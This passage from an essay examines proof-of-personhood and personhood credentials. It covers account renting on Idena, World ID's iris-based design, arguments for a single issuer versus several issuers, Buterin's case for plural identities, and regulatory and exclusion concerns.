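Cancelling doesn't prevent renting, because a person who is paid to cast one vote has no reason to cancel anything. Stallard proposes limiting how many benefits each person can claim. If people can collect either $100 in cash or a vote worth $100 to somebody else, they may as well take the cash. This works only if everyone is offered something they want for themselves, and a single election can't offer that.

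Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019, shows how extensive account renting can become. It used neither vouching nor biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all users had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles, each of which involved choosing the order of pictures that told a story. Bots failed the puzzles, and hardly anyone could solve enough of them in time for two accounts. Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings. Buying an account was risky because the seller could still withdraw this money after the sale, and the withdrawal destroyed the account.

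*Compressed to 0* (2024), by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, found that operators paid people to solve the puzzles and kept the secret keys to their accounts. A session took about 15 minutes and typically earned $14, in countries such as Indonesia and Russia, where the study put median hourly wages at $0.72 and $2.18 respectively. One Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

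Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. Ohlhaver holds none and was not paid for the work. As the founder, Nikulin had little reason to exaggerate how badly his system failed, though the failure helped to justify the new design Idena had by then adopted. Some of the groups may have been voluntary, since an operator could save members the trouble of keeping a computer running. Ohlhaver and colleagues could not always tell these groups from the exploitative ones, because the payments on the blockchain looked the same, but in either case 23 operators held the power of thousands of voters.

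World tries to prevent account sales by checking the user's face when the account is used. This should stop a buyer who has only the seller's phone, if the app asks for the check and a deepfake cannot pass it. It doesn't stop a seller who takes the check whenever the buyer tells them to. Idena's users had to prove their personhood again every few weeks, and the operators paid them each time. World itself warns of "human farms" that supply people on demand.

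Face checks do make renting more expensive. A scalper who has bought 1,000 World IDs could otherwise use them for years, but with a check at every purchase, 1,000 people must be at their phones when the tickets go on sale. That may be too much trouble for a concert, but it may well be worth paying for in an election, where each person needs to appear only once and the winner may control a great deal of money.

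## Personhood credentials and the choice of issuer

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "personhood credential" and defined it as a digital credential that lets people show online services that they are real people, not AIs, without disclosing any personal information. Its authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, Oxford and about twenty other organisations. The issuer is the body that checks a person and grants the credential. A passport office, a vouching network or a company with an Orb could each be an issuer.

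The first of their two requirements is that each issuer gives a person no more than one credential. Issuers must check whether an applicant already has one. Credentials must also expire, or holders must show from time to time that they are still the original owner. The second requirement is that nobody can link a person's pseudonyms at different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

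Because the limit is one credential "per issuer," a person can hold credentials from several issuers, whereas World wants to check everyone against a single list. Adler and colleagues say that a system may be local or global and need not use biometrics. A state could give a credential to everyone who has a tax number, and British Columbia already issues something similar. Issuers can also rely on someone else's check, as a charity would if it accepted passports. But at some point the person must have done something offline, such as applying for the passport, so that software can't collect credentials by itself.

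### Where World ID fits

Adler and colleagues discuss World ID mostly in footnotes. They name it as the largest proof-of-personhood system, with 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, and leave open whether it meets their definition. They also doubt that publishing the Orb's design fully settles whether the hardware can be trusted. The first two authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity. The paper discloses Altman's roles at both companies, thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for explaining how such systems work, and states that it does not endorse World ID.

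World ID appears to meet most of the definition. The search for matching iris codes enforces the limit of one credential per person, and service-specific pseudonyms keep a holder's accounts at different services separate. It is weaker at repeatedly checking who is using the credential, because a face check helps only when an app requests one.

Even if World ID qualifies as a personhood credential, the paper supports such credentials in general more than it supports iris scans or World as the issuer. Its authors disagreed about whether to base credentials on government IDs, vouching or biometrics, and whether one system should enroll people worldwide.

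Sada does not seem to have commented publicly on the paper. According to press reports from June 2026, he thinks that governments should issue legal identity and that other institutions could issue credentials on World's system. That would allow many issuers, but in the range of proofs World offered that October, only an Orb could establish uniqueness. A government could certify someone's age and a university their degree, while World still decided who counted as a new person. Adler and colleagues want several issuers that each make that decision for themselves.

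Manu Sporny, one of the paper's main authors, also gives governments a larger role than Sada does. In a message to a web-standards mailing list, Sporny agreed that governments should not be the only source of proof of personhood, but expected them to be "a primary source for some time to come".

### Five issuers or one

Suppose a ticket seller accepts credentials from five independent issuers and sells four tickets per credential. Someone with a credential from each issuer can buy 20 tickets. A scalper would need 1,000 such helpers to buy every ticket for a 20,000-seat arena, compared with 5,000 if each person could have only one credential.

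Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit. They point out that three credentials per person are much less of a problem than a hundred, and they think having a choice of issuers justifies the extra credentials. That seems right for concert tickets, but it is harder to accept for voting, partly because people would hold different numbers of credentials, so a well-connected dual national might have five votes and a refugee only one.

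A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same kind of ID card could also check with each other whether an applicant has already used theirs. But some people choose one issuer to avoid another, and Adler and colleagues ask when comparing records would be appropriate in such cases.

The main benefit of having several issuers is that fewer people are left without a credential. If five issuers each failed to reach 20% of the population, and those failures were independent, about one person in 3,000 would be unable to get any credential. The real share would be higher, because someone without papers may also lack a phone and live far from an Orb. Still, a person with damaged eyes can often get a passport, and a stateless person may have friends who can vouch for them.

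Using several issuers also avoids a single point of failure, but it makes a breach at one of them more likely. If each issuer had a 2% chance per year of having its signing key stolen, the chance that at least one of five would lose its key would be almost 10%. After a theft, a service could reject that issuer's credentials and keep accepting those from the other four. A service that relied on one global issuer would face a breach less often, but it would have no replacement.

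A single issuer would also have a great deal of power. People who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. It might decide which services could use its credentials, much as India's government requires private companies to apply before they can identify people through Aadhaar, the national biometric ID. If the system needed special hardware, such as the Orb, a hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents by restricting the hardware.

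### A second account for a whistleblower

World ID's pseudonyms stop services such as a forum and a bank from comparing their records on a person, but they don't stop a single service from linking that person's accounts. A nurse who posts on a professional forum under her own name might want to report dangerous practices at her hospital from a second account. If the forum requires World ID and allows one account per person, her phone will produce the same pseudonym as before, and the forum will turn her away. Even if the forum let her in, it could see that both accounts were hers.

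Adler and colleagues offer a partial solution. A site could let each credential holder open up to three accounts that the site cannot link to one another. For example, the phone could add a slot number, 1, 2 or 3, to the secret and the site's name before it calculates the pseudonym. The phone would prove that the slot number was in the allowed range without revealing it. The nurse would get three unrelated pseudonyms, and a fourth attempt would repeat one of them.

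A troll would get three accounts as well, and a forum that banned one could not find the other two. A forum can therefore set a strict limit per person and still choose to allow a second account. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to several verified accounts for some purposes.

The single-use tags in World ID 4.0 only prevent tracking between services, so they don't remove the problem. A forum that wants to allow only one account per person must still be able to detect the nurse's second registration. If the forum accepted credentials from another issuer, she could use one of those, provided she had one.

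### Buterin's case for several identities

Buterin (2025), in *Does digital identity have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" is short for zero-knowledge), doubts that many services would give the nurse her second account. He expects apps to follow their own commercial and political interests and assign each user one fixed identifier. An ordinary person can now easily open about five Google accounts. A strict one-per-person rule would limit them to one, so they might have less pseudonymity than today even if all the cryptography worked perfectly.

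Buterin's second objection, quoted by Biometric Update, is that "ZK on its own does not protect you from coercion". In the simple design he describes, a government that forces someone to hand over their secret number can calculate their pseudonym at every service and look up everything they have done there. He points out that the US government had begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. An employer could make similar demands of job applicants.

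Better design could make this harder. Buterin suggests that the user and the app calculate the pseudonym jointly, so that the user cannot prove which account is theirs without the app's help. Every app would then need an operator to take part, which rules out programs that run on a blockchain by themselves. Mobile ID World reports that World ID 4.0 lets people replace their keys. This could stop an official from continuing to use a copied key, but the official would still know what they had already learned from it.

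Buterin argues that even five identities per person wouldn't be enough, because an interrogator who knew the number could demand all five. This is a problem for the bounded limit that Adler and colleagues recommend, but how serious it is depends on whether people typically hold every credential available to them. If some people have two and others four, an interrogator can't tell whether someone has revealed all of theirs.

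He also wants a margin for mistakes. With only one spare identity, a single slip could permanently end a person's pseudonymity. It takes only 33 bits of information to pick out one person in the world, since each bit halves the number of candidates and 33 halvings reduce 8 billion people to about one. Word choice, posting times and favourite topics all provide some of those bits, and AI makes them easier to combine. Buterin says he once wrote an anonymous post in French and had a language model on his own computer translate it into English.

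#### What should a second identity cost?

Buterin thinks the cost of getting N identities should ideally be proportional to N². He reasons from voting, where someone with ten times the resources who gets ten times the votes also values each vote ten times as much, because they have more at stake in the result. Their total benefit is 100 times as large, so those votes should cost 100 times as much.

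The scalper sells four tickets per account at a profit of $400 each, so every new account brings in $1,600. At a flat price of $30 per identity, the scalper has no reason to stop. If N identities cost $30 × N² in total, the second adds $90, which the nurse might manage. The 27th adds $1,590 and the 28th $1,650, so the scalper stops at 27 accounts and 108 tickets.

But charging more for a person's 28th identity requires someone to know that it is the 28th. A central record of everyone's identities would defeat the purpose. Buterin proposes "pluralistic identity", in which no single issuer dominates. People could vouch for one another, or services could accept many kinds of ID, as most do now. Most people can get a second kind of ID with some effort, but each further kind is harder to get, so each extra identity takes more effort without anyone keeping count.

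This works less well for a formal election. Buterin argues that governance systems need only a rough indication of whether many accounts belong to one actor or to a loose group of independent people. That may be enough for likes on social media, but a losing candidate would be unlikely to accept the result if some voters had been able to vote three times.

Buterin worries most that one form of ID might approach 100% market share. Services would then have little reason to accept anything else, and everyone would be back to one identity. World is very far from that share, but it aims to reach everyone. Buterin would prefer that one-per-person systems supply the first trusted users for a worldwide vouching network, as he suggested in 2023.

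World does not seem to have answered the essay directly. The closest thing to a reply came earlier in 2025, when Blania told a conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that users are "fully anonymous to the platform" and that "even between platforms, you stay anonymous". This addresses tracking, a problem that Buterin agrees zero-knowledge proofs largely solve. It doesn't help the nurse, who has already told the forum her name, or a traveller who must unlock a phone on a border official's orders. A better reply would be that services remain free to allow several accounts or accept other issuers, but that would leave the decision with the services that Buterin distrusts.

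### Regulators and the right to be forgotten

IAPP reported that by the time of that conference, data protection authorities in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain had investigated World, and some had fined it or demanded that it delete data. In December 2024, the Bavarian authority, which supervises World for the EU, ordered it to offer a deletion procedure that complies with EU law and to erase some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, arguing that its newer system holds only anonymized data.

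Other authorities objected to how World had obtained people's data. South Korea's privacy commission fined the World Foundation and Tools for Humanity a total of about 1.1 billion won (roughly $800,000) in September 2024. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data World had collected there. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some authorities had already lifted their restrictions.

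The Bavarian case matters most for the design. EU data protection law does not cover truly anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person. World can argue that no single operator can recognise anyone from its fragment of an iris code. But the operators together must be able to recognise a returning pair of eyes for the duplicate check to work. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* makes a similar objection to the company's earlier claim that it stored no sensitive biometrics, which assumes that a code unique to each person is not sensitive. Splitting the code into fragments does not obviously settle the legal question of whether recognising someone without knowing their name counts as identifying them.

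Deletion also conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. A ticket seller might ban a scalper, who then asks World to delete everything. If the operators erase their fragments, the scalper can visit an Orb again and receive a new credential with a new pseudonym. To prevent this, the operators would have to keep enough to recognise the scalper's eyes, so they wouldn't have deleted everything. Adler and colleagues suggest a right to be forgotten as a check on issuers' power, but warn that making it too easy to cancel and replace a credential weakens the limit.

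An issuer that relies on passports has the same problem, because it must keep a record of which document numbers people have used. But a state can replace a passport after a leak, which is impossible with an iris.

### Whom people trust, and whether they can refuse

There is little research on which issuers people would choose. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) is a user study based on interviews with 23 people in the US and Europe. Participants suggested expiry dates, periodic biometric checks and government supervision of how credentials are issued. The interviews can show what people care about, but there are too few to show how common those concerns are. The suggestions don't fully support either side, since they combine state oversight with the biometrics that Sada favours.

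Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* warns that government involvement increases concerns about surveillance and misuse. Adler and colleagues add that a government might force services to hand over their records, so a government-issued credential must keep its holder's activity private even if that happens.

A free choice of issuer would also mean little if people could not refuse all of them. Barnett of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that private proofs would make it easier for sites to demand ID. Adler and colleagues warn that even when proof is voluntary, readers may discount what unverified people say or call it disinformation.

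This pressure can build without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical forum with 800 people and 200 bots, an account has an 80% chance of being a person before anyone verifies. Once 600 people have verified, 200 people and 200 bots remain unverified, so the chance for an unverified account falls to 50%. After another 100 verify, it falls to 33%. Each person who verifies makes those who haven't look more suspicious, including those who stayed out because they feared their government or couldn't get a credential.

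Adler and colleagues reply that doing nothing is also risky. If bots overwhelm the internet, sites may demand legal names, which would be worse for privacy than a personhood credential. They suggest that exclusion would be less likely if sites asked for credentials only for optional extras and kept the basic service open to everyone. Sites may not do this voluntarily, but courts and legislators can set limits. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled that banks may not require people's Aadhaar details to open an account.
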